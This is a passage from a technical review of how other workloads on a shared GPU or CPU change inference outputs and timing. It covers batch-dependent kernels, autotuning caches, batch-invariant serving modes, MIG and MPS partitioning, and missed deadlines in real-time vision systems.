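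*Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* comes closer to testing the effect of free resources. It concerns research systems that alter kernels at launch to fit the SMs that are free. For example, µShare changes the size of thread blocks, and LithOS breaks kernels into smaller pieces. Another user's activity can then change how a kernel groups its additions, even without a speed test.

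The researchers compared such systems with ordinary ways of sharing in 1,000 trials with matched inputs. The outputs were bitwise identical to those from a GPU with no other users under MPS, MIG and Green Contexts (an NVIDIA feature that assigns SMs to part of a program), but not under µShare or LithOS. The researchers tested their own reconstruction of LithOS, based on its published description.

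They also had the language model Llama-3.1 choose the next token for the same text 100 times, always picking the token with the highest score. Altering the kernels changed the token in five of the 100 repetitions. When they left the kernels alone and only ran them on different SMs, every score stayed the same. They ran the unaltered kernels under "matched interference", which presumably means competing work on the GPU, but they don't describe it.

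The five changed tokens show that dividing the work differently can alter a model's answer. The researchers changed the division themselves to emulate a neighbour's effect, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real neighbour would alter an answer. The MPS and MIG result, which is more useful to most operators, suggests that neither changes the output as long as the software launches the same kernels with the same configuration.

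The missing experiment for autotuning is to build the same engine 100 times on an otherwise idle GPU and 100 times beside a heavy workload, then compare the kernels chosen and the outputs on a fixed input. If the other workload matters, builds from different sets should differ more than builds from the same set.

### Saving the results of the speed test

The usual remedy is to save the timings and reuse them. TensorRT has a timing cache that records how long each candidate kernel took for a given type of layer. If a later build uses the same cache, it doesn't time those layers again, so it makes the same choices however busy the GPU is. An editable version of the cache lets the user choose the kernel for each layer.

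OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* describes a similar cache for XLA. The cache is off by default. When it is on, XLA normally still times any operation that the cache lacks, so the routines chosen for a model with a few new operations may still depend on load. A stricter setting makes compilation fail if an entry is missing. TensorRT's cache is also incomplete, because it covers only the most common layer types.

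A saved choice is repeatable, but if another workload disturbed the original speed test, every later build that uses the cache may get a different routine from the one a test on an idle GPU would have selected. It is therefore best to create the cache on a GPU with no other work and a locked clock frequency. The timings also apply only to one type of GPU, and OpenXLA users are responsible for discarding old entries when the compiler changes.

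Another option is to skip the speed test. TensorFlow has a setting that uses the first available algorithm instead of the fastest, and XLA can do something similar. The slowdown depends on how good the fixed choice is. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, across the eight shapes from real models, fixed configurations took 1.4% longer than the best ones found at the median and 21.9% longer in the worst case.

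### When the matrix library changes its routine

By default, cuBLAS chooses its matrix-multiplication routines by rules, not by a speed test. But it guarantees repeatable results only under the conditions listed in NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), and a neighbouring workload could affect some of them.

| What changes the routine | Can a neighbour cause it? | Does ordinary inference meet it? |
|---|---|---|
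| A different number of SMs | Not directly, but it may affect which partition a job gets | Yes, if the job moves to another partition or GPU |
| Several active streams | No, only the program's own streams | Only if the program runs streams in parallel |
| Too little memory for emulated double precision | Yes, under time slicing or MPS | Rarely, since most models use lower precision |
| The experimental autotuning mode | Probably, by disturbing the timings | Only if the program selects it |

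The number of SMs matters because a library tries to use all of them. Suppose a multiplication has 16 output tiles. On a whole H100 with 132 SMs, the library might split each sum into eight parts to create 128 blocks. In a MIG partition with 16 SMs, the 16 tiles already occupy every SM, so the library might not split the sums. The two versions add the products in different orders and may round to different totals.

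Other customers can't resize a partition while a job is using it, but if they have taken the larger partitions, a cloud provider may restart the job in a smaller one. Their demand then affects the model's arithmetic, even though their programs never use its partition. An operator can prevent this by requesting the same GPU type and partition size each time.

If a program gives each parallel stream its own workspace as a remedy, it has to supply that workspace again whenever it assigns a stream to a cuBLAS handle, because the assignment returns the library to its default workspace. NVIDIA expects to change the behaviour of parallel streams in a future release.

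Memory shortage is the one exception that a neighbour could trigger during inference. It applies to a feature that emulates double-precision multiplication to make it faster. The library converts each number into several 8-bit integers, multiplies these on fast low-precision circuits, and combines the results. This can take up to 8 gigabytes of workspace, while the recommended workspace on an H100 is normally 32 mebibytes. If the program hasn't set aside enough, the library tries to allocate more GPU memory during the call. If that fails, it uses the ordinary double-precision routine for that call.

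Suppose an emulated multiplication needs 6 gigabytes of workspace and the GPU has 10 free, so it runs as usual. If another workload then takes 5 gigabytes, the next request for workspace fails, and the library switches to a routine that rounds differently. The result can therefore change between calls in the same process. MIG prevents this, and so does reserving enough workspace in advance.

Even so, this is unlikely to change a typical model's answer. The program has to enable emulation, and the exception doesn't cover the library's separate method for single precision. With the default settings, emulation is at least as accurate as ordinary double precision, so switching between them should alter only the last few of about 16 digits. That difference could matter for an input placed exactly on a decision boundary, like those in the attack on the linear classifier, or for a scientific program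 that needs every bit to match.

The experimental autotuning mode, however, benchmarks several algorithms and stores the fastest one in the program's handle, so a new process has to run the benchmark again. NVIDIA doesn't list this mode among the exceptions to its guarantee, but another workload could presumably affect the benchmark's result, as with any other speed test.

### CPU cores and resized machines

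Models that run on CPUs can also give different results when their resources change. Schlögl and colleagues tested 64 CPU configurations and found between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model. The outputs on each CPU did not vary from run to run, so the differences came from the type of processor and the number of cores.

A CPU divides a convolution among its cores, and each core uses wide instructions that process several numbers at once. With more cores, each gets a smaller share of the work. When the share is too small for the widest instructions, the software uses narrower ones, which group the additions differently. Intel's Ice Lake processors gave different results from the older Skylake and Cascade Lake on machines with two cores, but the same results on machines with four. With 16 or more cores, all the tested Intel processors newer than Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge gave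 the same results.

The number of cores can also change a model's output on a single type of processor. ResNet18, converted to 16-bit numbers, gave three different outputs on AMD's Rome processors, depending on how many cores the machine had.

If a customer resizes a cloud machine from 8 cores to 16, the model may therefore give slightly different scores, even though its weights, input and software are the same. Moving the machine to a host with a newer processor can also change the scores. These changes are easy to overlook if automatic scaling replaces one size of machine with another as demand rises.

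A neighbour that only competes for CPU time doesn't reduce the number of cores the program detects, so it should delay the result without changing it. It could change the result if the program sets its number of threads according to the current load, or if the provider moves the customer to a different machine to make room. To reproduce an output computed on a CPU, an operator needs to record the processor type, the number of cores and the software version.

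## Requests from other users in the same batch

A speed test usually chooses kernels once, before a program starts its real work, but a language-model server also chooses them while it runs, partly according to how many requests it is processing. Another user's request in the same serving program can therefore change a model's output, and this is the best-documented way for one workload to affect another's output. In tests from 2026, changing only the load or the order of requests altered the text of 29% to 60% of answers and the final result in 1% to 4%.

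### From traffic to a different total

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang regroup requests between decode steps. New requests join the batch as soon as there is room and finished ones leave, so the batch size changes with traffic.

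During decode, each request contributes one row to the matrices that the model multiplies, so a batch of 200 requests makes 200 rows. When there are few rows, the library may split each long sum across several streaming multiprocessors (SMs) to keep them busy, but when there are many, it can give each SM whole sums.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers on two SMs. Suppose the numbers are 1230, 4, 3 and 4, in the decimal format that keeps three significant digits.

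- If the request is alone, each SM adds two of the numbers. The first gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and the second gets 7. Together they make 1237, which rounds to 1240.
- If three other requests share the batch, one SM adds the whole row from left to right. Each small number disappears in rounding, and the total stays at 1230.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints part of a real kernel that makes this kind of choice. The kernel computes attention, the step in which a model draws on all the earlier tokens. To decide how many parts to split the work into, it divides 528 by eight times the number of requests, rounds up, and caps the result at 64. If the texts are long, it splits a request on its own into 64 parts, each request in a batch of four into 17, and each request in a batch of 16 into five. With 66 or more requests, it doesn't split the work at all.

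Traffic can also change how the server processes a prompt, because a busy server may split a long prompt into chunks and process them between other users' decode steps. Thinking Machines explains why this can matter for a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. A prompt of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 tokens are already cached and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Using five blocks instead of four changes how the kernel groups the sums.

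A request that has already finished can still affect a later one, because the server can reuse the first request's cached data if both prompts begin with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1-8B's scores with and without this reuse. With vLLM's default settings, only 3 of 14 pairs matched bit for bit. The paper also compared prompts run alone with the same prompts in batches of various sizes and orders, and 177 of 296 pairs matched.

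### Batch sizes that give identical results

Changing the batch doesn't always change the result. Cankaya kept one request fixed and varied how many others ran beside it. During decode, adjacent batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the fixed request exactly the same log-probabilities. At a given sequence length, the same batch sizes matched each other for every prompt, but matches became rarer as the text got longer.

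Cankaya attributes the groups to kernels that work best with certain dimensions, so that several batch sizes share the same order of additions. As the text grows, attention sums more terms, and the kernel and the division of work may change again.

In prefill, by contrast, the differences between batch sizes shrank as prompts grew and disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. A long prompt already supplies thousands of rows, so adding more requests no longer changes which kernel the library uses.

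These patterns follow no simple rule that an operator could rely on. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on one sequence at a time and then in batches of 8, 16 and 32. Batching changed nothing with 512-token sequences, but with 384-token sequences it changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps in the batches of 8 and 16, and at none in the batch of 32. The total number of rows doesn't explain this, because 8 sequences of 512 tokens (4,096 rows) matched the single run while 16 sequences of 384 tokens (6,144 rows) did not. Someone who tests a server at only one length could wrongly conclude that batching has no effect.

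### From one token to a different answer

Most changes in the scores are too small to change the chosen token. In *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, Yashwanth (2025) multiplied random inputs by random matrices, with each input processed once alone and once in a batch of 16. The results differed slightly, but the largest of the 1,024 outputs was the same in all 10,000 trials. If the rounding errors had been independent, the largest output should have changed in about 136 trials in bfloat16. Yashwanth attributes this to correlated errors, which tend to move the scores together and keep their ranking.

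That is a mild test, because it covers a single multiplication and a language model performs hundreds in sequence. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a whole model's outputs at batch sizes of 1 and 32, and the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62 steps, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. In bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely, the top token changed at about 1% of steps.

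The longer an answer is, the more likely it is to contain one of these rare changes. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would contain at least one change 61% of the time. After the first change, the model generates every later token from different preceding text.

Thinking Machines showed this with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model. It requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, with random sampling switched off. The server returned 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 different texts later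 on.

The article doesn't give the batch sizes during this test, but the 1,000 identical completions described earlier are a good control. They came from batch-invariant kernels, so the differences in this test must have come from the batch-dependent kernels.

Gond and colleagues measured how quickly two outputs for the same request diverge after their first difference. They generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests with Llama-3.1-8B, first one request at a time and then at six requests per second. In the 80 requests they plot, hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference. After that, for most requests, almost no tokens matched before the next difference. This probably overstates the change in meaning, because a single inserted word shifts every later token and makes them all count as different.

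When a model acts as an agent, a changed token may lead it to take a different action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that checks the account first in one run and passes the same case to a human in another. The example is an illustration, not a measured result, and the paper is mainly about random sampling, but a token changed by rounding would have the same consequences.

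### How often answers change

Two studies from November 2026 measured changes in final answers as well as in text. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave SGLang the 1,319 school-level word problems of the GSM8K benchmark eight at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave vLLM 3,380 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, then gave it the same questions in a different order.

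| Test | Text changed | Final answer changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B at three loads (Xin and colleagues) | 59.9% | 2.5% | 93.7–94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B at three loads (Xin and colleagues) | 36.7% | 1.2% | 94.6–94.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with questions reordered (Rane) | 29.0% | 3.6% | About 86% in each order |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Xin and colleagues count a problem if it changed anywhere across the three loads, whereas Rane averages over pairs of runs. In both studies, many texts changed but few final answers did. Overall accuracy hardly changed because about as many answers became right as became wrong. In Rane's test, 1.7% of questions switched between right and wrong, while accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

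An operator who checks only the benchmark score would therefore miss the effect. In one of Rane's examples, the model correctly answered 26 to a word problem in all three runs of the standard set-up. When Rane switched on the reuse of cached prompts, the first 46% of the text's characters matched the earlier output, then an extra word appeared, and the calculation ended at 13.

Long answers are the most likely to change. After reordering, about 6% of answers to a set of difficult mathematics problems switched between right and wrong, compared with less than 0.5% of answers to general-knowledge questions.

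### Load from outside the server

A program outside the server could also change the batch by slowing the GPU down. Suppose 20 requests arrive each second and each takes 2 seconds, so about 40 are in progress at any time. If another process slows the server until each request takes 2.5 seconds, the batch grows from about 40 to about 50, even though requests still arrive at the same rate, and the library may then split its sums differently.

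A neighbouring workload that only causes delays could therefore change a language model's outputs, even if the model uses no atomic additions. This follows from how servers form batches, but nobody appears to have tested it by running a known workload beside a server and recording the batch sizes and outputs.

When Rane restarted the server and submitted the same questions in the same order, 24.6% of the texts still changed, and 1.4% of the results switched between right and wrong. Individual kernels normally repeat exactly under fixed conditions, so some condition must have differed between the runs. Rane suggests three possibilities: the make-up of the batches, the choice of kernels, and preemption, in which the server pauses a request because memory has run short. Most runs had about 1,900 preemptions.

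The GPU was also running other jobs, which could have influenced any of the three. Rane doesn't describe these jobs and didn't repeat the test without them, so their effect is unknown. With batch-invariant kernels, every restart produced identical text, so the differences must have depended on how the default kernels respond to the batch or on which kernels the server chose.

### What the neighbouring requests contain

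In Cankaya's experiments, replacing the tokens in neighbouring requests never changed a single bit of the fixed request's result, as long as the batch kept its shape. This is expected, because a request's own sums in a matrix multiplication don't include other requests' rows.

Some software is an exception. The attention kernel that Bao and colleagues describe splits work based partly on the average length of the texts in the batch. In a batch of 16, it splits a long request's work into five parts if the average is at least 32 pages, but into three if the average is between 4 and 31. Other users can therefore change the order of additions by sending shorter texts, even if the number of requests stays the same.

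In some models that use FP8, an 8-bit number format, the content of other users' requests can itself affect the output. Before converting numbers to FP8, software multiplies or divides them by a scale so they fit the format's range. Xin and colleagues point out that one common method derives a single scale from the whole batch. A large number computed from one user's request can then change how the software rounds the numbers for everyone else's requests.

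As a simplified example, suppose a format keeps two significant digits, and the software divides every number in the batch by a scale that turns the largest into 90. If the largest number is 9, the scale is 0.1. A value of 3.17 becomes 31.7, which rounds to 32 and converts back to 3.2. If another user's request contains 13.5, the scale becomes 0.15. The same value then becomes 21.1, which rounds to 21 and converts back to 3.15. Using a separate scale for each token, or one fixed in advance, prevents other requests from changing the rounding in this way.

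Another user's sampling settings can also change a model's output. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with random sampling from a fixed seed, which should give the same text every time. It did when every request in the batch used the same kind of sampling. When one other request always took the top token, or used a different sampling rule, the results changed in all 20 cases they tried.

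### Experts with limited room

In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' requests can affect outputs more than they do through rounding if the server limits how many tokens each expert may take from a batch. Suppose an expert has room for four tokens and the router's top choice for five tokens is that expert. The fifth must go to another expert or skip that layer. Whether a user's token is the fifth depends on what other users have sent. A different set of weights then processes the token, so its scores could change much more than they would if only the order of additions changed. Hayes and colleagues pointed out this dependence on other requests in 2024.

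Current open serving systems don't seem to limit how many tokens each expert accepts in normal use, although the evidence is indirect. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts from a Qwen mixture-of-experts model. Xin and colleagues ran a request to another such model alongside up to 32 short, long or mixed requests, and with batch-invariant processing the request's output stayed identical to the last bit. If a full expert had rejected tokens, some of these outputs should have changed, but the tests may never have filled an expert.

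The clearest statement comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model with many experts from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to the report, the company built its kernels so that a token's output is bitwise identical wherever the token stands in the batch. That would be impossible if experts rejected tokens once they were full. There is no comparable evidence for closed commercial services. Hydari and Iqbal list the load on experts as a possible reason why such services give varying answers, but they offer no measurements.

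### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

The most direct fix is to add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. The simplest way to do this for matrix multiplication is to use one kernel configuration for all matrix sizes. When Thinking Machines did this, its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

Attention is harder, because a request with a long text has to be split into parts to keep the GPU busy. The usual method chooses the number of parts based on the batch and divides the text evenly, so 1,000 cached tokens split four ways become four parts of 250. The boundaries therefore depend on the batch. Thinking Machines instead fixes the size of each part. With a size of 256, the same tokens become three parts of 256 and one of 232, and the boundaries stay in the same places whatever else is in the batch.

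Both vLLM and SGLang now offer modes based on such kernels. The measured cost varies enormously.

| Measured by | Software and model | Cost compared with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Early kernels in vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short texts |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | 24–36% less throughput |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, three large models | Up to 74% less throughput |
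| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, 30B and 70B models | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, 30B and 70B models | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Rane | vLLM, Qwen3-4B on a consumer GPU | About 4% slower |

Rane's figure is only a rough guide, because other jobs were using the GPU. The test also ran up to 128 requests at once on a fairly small GPU, where splitting sums probably helps little. The large slowdowns come from tests of bigger models on data-centre GPUs, and the largest include time requests spent waiting in a growing queue.

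These modes don't always achieve batch invariance either. Qin and colleagues found that both produced matching outputs in all 296 comparisons between batches with Llama 3.1-8B. With Gemma3-4B, vLLM's mode matched in 193 or 242 of the 296, depending on the attention kernels, and SGLang's in 206 or 256. Some of the kernels still adapted to the shape of the batch. They also built their own server, Vosti, and used software to prove, under stated assumptions, that scheduling and batching can't change its output. Vosti's outputs matched in every test, but it is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

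### Checking tokens after generating them

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every user's requests to provide a guarantee that few users need. In their example, a server with ten ordinary requests produces 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raises this to 931. If the eleventh user needs a repeatable answer, SGLang has to switch the whole batch to its slower, batch-invariant kernels, and the rate drops to 415.

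When a request needs a repeatable answer, LLM-42 keeps the fast kernels and checks the tokens afterwards. It produced 911 tokens per second in one example.

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with others, so the first token is always the same.
2. It then generates a group of further tokens, for example 64, in the ordinary batch with other users' requests.
3. A second pass recomputes these tokens all at once. This pass always has the same shape, so it always adds in the same order.
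4. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the second pass's own token at that point, and discards the rest of the group.
5. It replaces the cached data from the fast run with the data from the second pass, so that no small differences carry over into later tokens.

The user receives only tokens that have passed the check. Other users' requests can still cause mismatches, but these now delay the answer without changing it.

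Small groups of tokens make the checking pass inefficient, while large groups waste more work after a mismatch. The server generated about 7% more tokens than it delivered with groups of 32 tokens, and 46% more with groups of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks small groups from several requests in one pass. When it checked 64 tokens from each of eight requests together, it recomputed between 0% and 11% of the tokens across eight workloads, even when every request needed a repeatable answer.

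LLM-42 is best suited to workloads where few requests need repeatability. When 2% of requests needed it, the typical response time rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds. Xin and colleagues, who developed a competing system, measured larger slowdowns after adapting LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang. With all requests repeatable, its typical response time was four to five times that of their own system. They checked their adapted version against the official one, and the two differed by no more than 1.1% in normal serving. On a batch of long documents, LLM-42 was slightly faster than their system when at most 20% of requests needed repeatability.

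### Padding every batch to the same size

Zhao and colleagues take a third approach with their system, CoRun, which keeps the shape of the batch constant. Most fast kernels give a row the same result regardless of its position, provided the number of rows doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt by itself and runs every decode step with exactly 256 rows. If only 100 requests are active, the other 156 rows contain padding. CoRun also stops attention from splitting its work during decode, since the usual way of splitting depends on the lengths of the other texts.

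For a batch of 32 requests, one decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with default settings, 88.4 with vLLM's batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun. Across three large models and six workloads, CoRun had 15% to 324% higher throughput than the batch-invariant mode. As a check, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts alone and then together on each model. The tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly, though each answer was at most eight tokens long.

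CoRun's padding wastes computation when there is little traffic. With one active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once it padded to more than 64 rows. CoRun also handles prompts one at a time, so users wait for each other. In a test with recorded traffic, 256 requests arrived at once, and CoRun spent the first 30 seconds on prompts before it generated any further tokens. It suits large offline jobs, such as running a benchmark, much better than a chat service with varying demand.

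### Whether invariant kernels have to be slow

DeepSeek's experience seems to contradict the objection that batch-invariant kernels are too slow. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead during decode as "negligible" and says the company's matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual split version in most major scenarios.

For attention, DeepSeek uses two kernels. The first gives each sequence to a single SM, which is efficient as long as every SM has work. With 140 sequences and 132 SMs, the first 132 sequences fill the GPU, but the last eight would leave 124 SMs idle. The second kernel spreads each of those eight over several SMs. DeepSeek designed it to add in the same order as the first, so a sequence gets the same result from either one. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped splitting sums in most cases.

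The report's section on these kernels gives no timings, so the word "negligible" is hard to assess on its own. But Xin and colleagues provide some independent support. They ran SGLang with DeepGEMM and their own kernels for combining results from several GPUs, and left everything else at the default settings. GPU time per token rose by 0.6% for one model and 2.8% for the other.

Gond and colleagues measured the early batch-invariant matrix multiplication from Thinking Machines at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. Thinking Machines had itself described its kernels as unoptimised. Gond and colleagues concede that faster ones may be feasible, but argue that these would take extensive work for each model and type of hardware. DeepSeek did that work for its own models. The measured slowdown therefore applies to the general-purpose kernels tested and doesn't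 show that batch invariance is slow in itself. The engineering effort is still a burden for anyone who runs many different models.

Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues, reduces part of this effort. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once chosen, and that the batch affects the result mainly by changing which kernel is chosen. Detent finds the few values through which the batch influences that choice and fixes them before the server starts. It took 4–17% more time per token than the default settings. However, an operator has to tune it for the expected traffic. In the worst case they tested, settings tuned for short chats made a server for long documents about four times slower than necessary.

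New kernels can also bring the problem back. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents, all ones for which batch size matters, and confirmed that 19 gave different results in different batches. The agents' developers had selected for speed and for results that were correct within a tolerance, and neither test detects a change in the last few bits.

### Cheaper partial remedies

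Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models to leave a wider gap between the top two scores, to try to make them less sensitive to batching. On GSM8K, the share of answers that differed between a single run and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Near-ties became rarer, but those that remained flipped as easily as before, so this method can't guarantee the same answer every time.

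An operator who only needs to reproduce an answer later can record the batch size at each step. Cankaya notes that this adds only one whole number per pass through the model, because the hardware and software normally stay the same while the server runs. If the software also lets the lengths, contents or settings of other requests affect the output, the operator would have to record those too.

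## Late answers: when slower execution changes what a system does

Another workload on the same machine can also change what a system does by delaying the model's results, even if the results themselves are identical. Many systems act on whatever they have when time runs out, so their behaviour depends on speed as well as input. A robot drops camera frames that it has no time to process. A chess program with one second per move plays the best move it has found by then, and it examines fewer moves on a busy machine. A coding agent, which is a language model that runs commands and reads the results, may give up on a slow command and carry on without its output.

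### A camera at 30 frames a second

Suppose a camera sends 30 frames a second, one every 33.3 milliseconds, and an object detector running alone on the GPU takes 25 milliseconds per frame. It finishes each frame before the next one arrives, so the system loses none. When another workload shares the GPU, the detector takes 45 milliseconds. It still finds the same objects in each frame it processes, but it can process at most 22 frames a second. The number of frames the system loses depends on the software around the detector.

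| Situation | Frames used per second | Frames lost per second | Average age of the latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 30 | 0 | 42 ms |
| With neighbour, start on the newest frame at once | 22.2 | 7.8 | 83 ms |
| With neighbour, wait for the next new frame | 15 | 15 | 78 ms |
| With neighbour, discard results that take over 33.3 ms | 0 | 30 | No results |

A result's age is the time since the camera took the frame it is based on. If a car approaches at 50 kilometres an hour, it is on average 0.6 metres closer than the system reports when the detector runs alone, and 1.2 metres closer when the detector runs alongside another workload and starts on the newest frame. Queueing the frames would avoid losing any, but the system would fall another quarter of a second behind every second.

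A detector that waits for a new frame loses twice as many frames but gives slightly fresher results, because it never starts on a frame that is already old. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) found the same effect in *Towards Streaming Perception*, a study of real-time vision in which leaving the detector idle sometimes helped.

With a strict deadline, a result is late if the slowdown factor exceeds the deadline divided by the normal running time, here 33.3/25, or about 1.33. Every frame would therefore be on time at a slowdown factor of 1.3 and late at 1.4. Real systems can have much less slack. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen et al., 2026) gave a vision-language model frames from a robot's camera and half a second to choose between going forward, left, right or stopping. One version took 490 milliseconds on average and met the deadline 73.9% of the time. If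 another workload on the same hardware slowed it by 3%, its average time would exceed the deadline.

With a second GPU, the system could process every frame by alternating frames between the two, but each result would still take 45 milliseconds. *Chanakya* (2021), a paper on real-time vision, makes the same point about adding GPUs.

### Waiting for a turn

Under time slicing, the model's kernels may have to wait for the neighbour, but they run at normal speed once they start. *Programmable GPU-Accelerated dApps for Real-Time Edge Inference and ISAC* (Villa, Belgiovine and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a GH200 running 5G base station software. A small program on the same GPU analysed each slot of radio signal. The slots arrived in bursts of three, half a millisecond apart.

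The program typically took 36 microseconds per slot with MPS and 41 with MIG, but 502 with time slicing. The wait depended on the slot's position in the burst: the first slot took 703 microseconds, the second 502 and the third 323, because after the first two the base station was still processing the next slot. The slowest 1% of slots exceeded the half-millisecond budget. A version of the program that ran on the CPU took 594 microseconds, so time slicing removed most of the GPU's advantage.

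The wait tends to grow with the number of processes. *Visual Perception Engine* (2025) describes a system that runs several vision tasks on one robot. Turning on MPS raised its rate from 15.2 to 21.2 images per second with four tasks, and from 8.8 to 15.5 with eight.

In *VUDA*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted missed deadlines on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. A model called SegFormer-B0 labelled the pixels of street scenes while another program drew graphics at 60 frames a second. The model had 33.33 milliseconds per image and missed that deadline 80.1% of the time under default time slicing. Giving the model higher priority and 16-millisecond slices reduced this to 61.6%. Both figures are for the middle of three graphics loads, which the researchers chose because the methods' results differed there. At a lighter load, the model met the deadline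 with the default settings.

### Competing for SMs and memory

When Xu and colleagues let the two programs in that test run at the same time, using an arrangement modelled on MPS, the model did worse and missed every deadline. When they also gave each program half of the SMs, all 1,861 inferences finished in time, the slowest in 31.61 milliseconds. The neighbour was a graphics program, so the result may not carry over to two ordinary models under MPS, but it shows that running programs at the same time instead of in turns doesn't guarantee a faster answer.

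One reason is that kernels still compete for room on the SMs. *Mosaic* (Strati, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that when two kernels have equal priority, the GPU places all the blocks of the first before any of the second. If the neighbour's kernel has more blocks than fit on the GPU at once, the model's kernel must wait until the GPU has placed the last of them. Even then it may get less room than usual. According to a simple model in *Roomie* (2026), a paper on running several models on one GPU, a kernel with only half its usual number of active warps takes twice as long. That is probably too pessimistic for kernels limited by memory speed, since *Mosaic* found that fewer active blocks can reduce competition for memory.

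Kernels on separate SMs can still slow each other down through the L2 cache and the GPU's memory. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PairSight*, describe the running time of an operation approximately as

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared).

T_compute is the time for arithmetic, N_miss is the number of trips to the shared cache and memory, L_base is the normal time per trip, and Q_shared is the extra queueing caused by the neighbour. For example, take one operation with 20 microseconds of arithmetic and 50 trips of 0.6 microseconds, and another with 44 microseconds of arithmetic and 10 such trips. Both take 50 microseconds alone. If the neighbour adds 0.4 microseconds to each trip, the first takes 70 microseconds and the second only 54. (A real GPU hides part of the waiting by working on other warps.)

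Measurements on an A100 are consistent with this. When two programs ran on separate SMs, operations dominated by arithmetic hardly slowed down, but the same memory-heavy operation could take anywhere from about as long as usual to more than twice as long, depending on the other program. Strati and colleagues found a similar range on an RTX 3090, where a matrix-vector multiplication with its own SMs took 1.02 to 2.15 times as long beside another program as it did alone.

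Whole models usually mix both kinds of operation. Liu and colleagues found that the image classifier ResNet-50, when given a small share of the SMs, took up to 1.31 times as long alongside a larger classifier as alongside the language model BERT. Strati and colleagues ran ResNet-50 under existing schedulers designed to limit such interference. With some neighbouring workloads, the time within which 99% of its inferences finished still rose to 3.4 times its normal value.

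### What partitions prevent

MIG's separate hardware partitions remove most of this competition. Schieffer and colleagues note that earlier comparisons generally showed less interference under MIG than under MPS.

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, measured how often a second process made image classifiers miss deadlines on an A100. They found the highest rate at which each of six classifiers could run alone without a late result, then added the second process and gradually raised its rate. Each deadline was close to the shortest time in which the classifier could reliably finish, so a small disturbance was enough to make it late. For medium-sized classifiers, ordinary sharing caused the most late results, MPS caused far fewer, and MIG caused almost none. The largest classifiers had some late results even under MIG when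 the second process ran at a high rate. The smallest rarely missed a deadline under any arrangement.

To test whether MIG keeps language models from delaying a base station, Yet and colleagues sent requests from up to 20 clients to a model in one partition while 5G software ran in another. A median of 99.984% of the base station's user traffic was on time, the same as with no clients.

Partitioning a GPU doesn't protect its workloads from a shared power limit. On the Jetson Orin Nano, which has no MIG, Martín and colleagues gave two models separate SMs. Together the models reached the device's limit of about 20 watts, the clock speed fell to almost half its maximum, and many results were late. On the larger Orin AGX, which can draw 50 watts, the same division of SMs worked nearly as well as MIG.

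| Cause of delay | Time slicing | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a turn on the whole GPU | Yes | Not between MPS programs | No |
| Competing for room on an SM | No | Yes, unless the SMs are partitioned | No |
| Competing for L2 cache and memory | Little, though cached data may be lost between turns | Yes | Little |
| Lower clock speed at the power limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MIG can also slow a model down, because a model in a partition can't use the rest of the GPU, even when the rest is idle. In tests by Martín and colleagues, the classifier ViT-B/16 processed 95 images a second on the whole A100 but only 76 in a partition with three of the GPU's seven compute slices. The partition makes timing more predictable, but the lower speed makes some deadlines impossible to meet.

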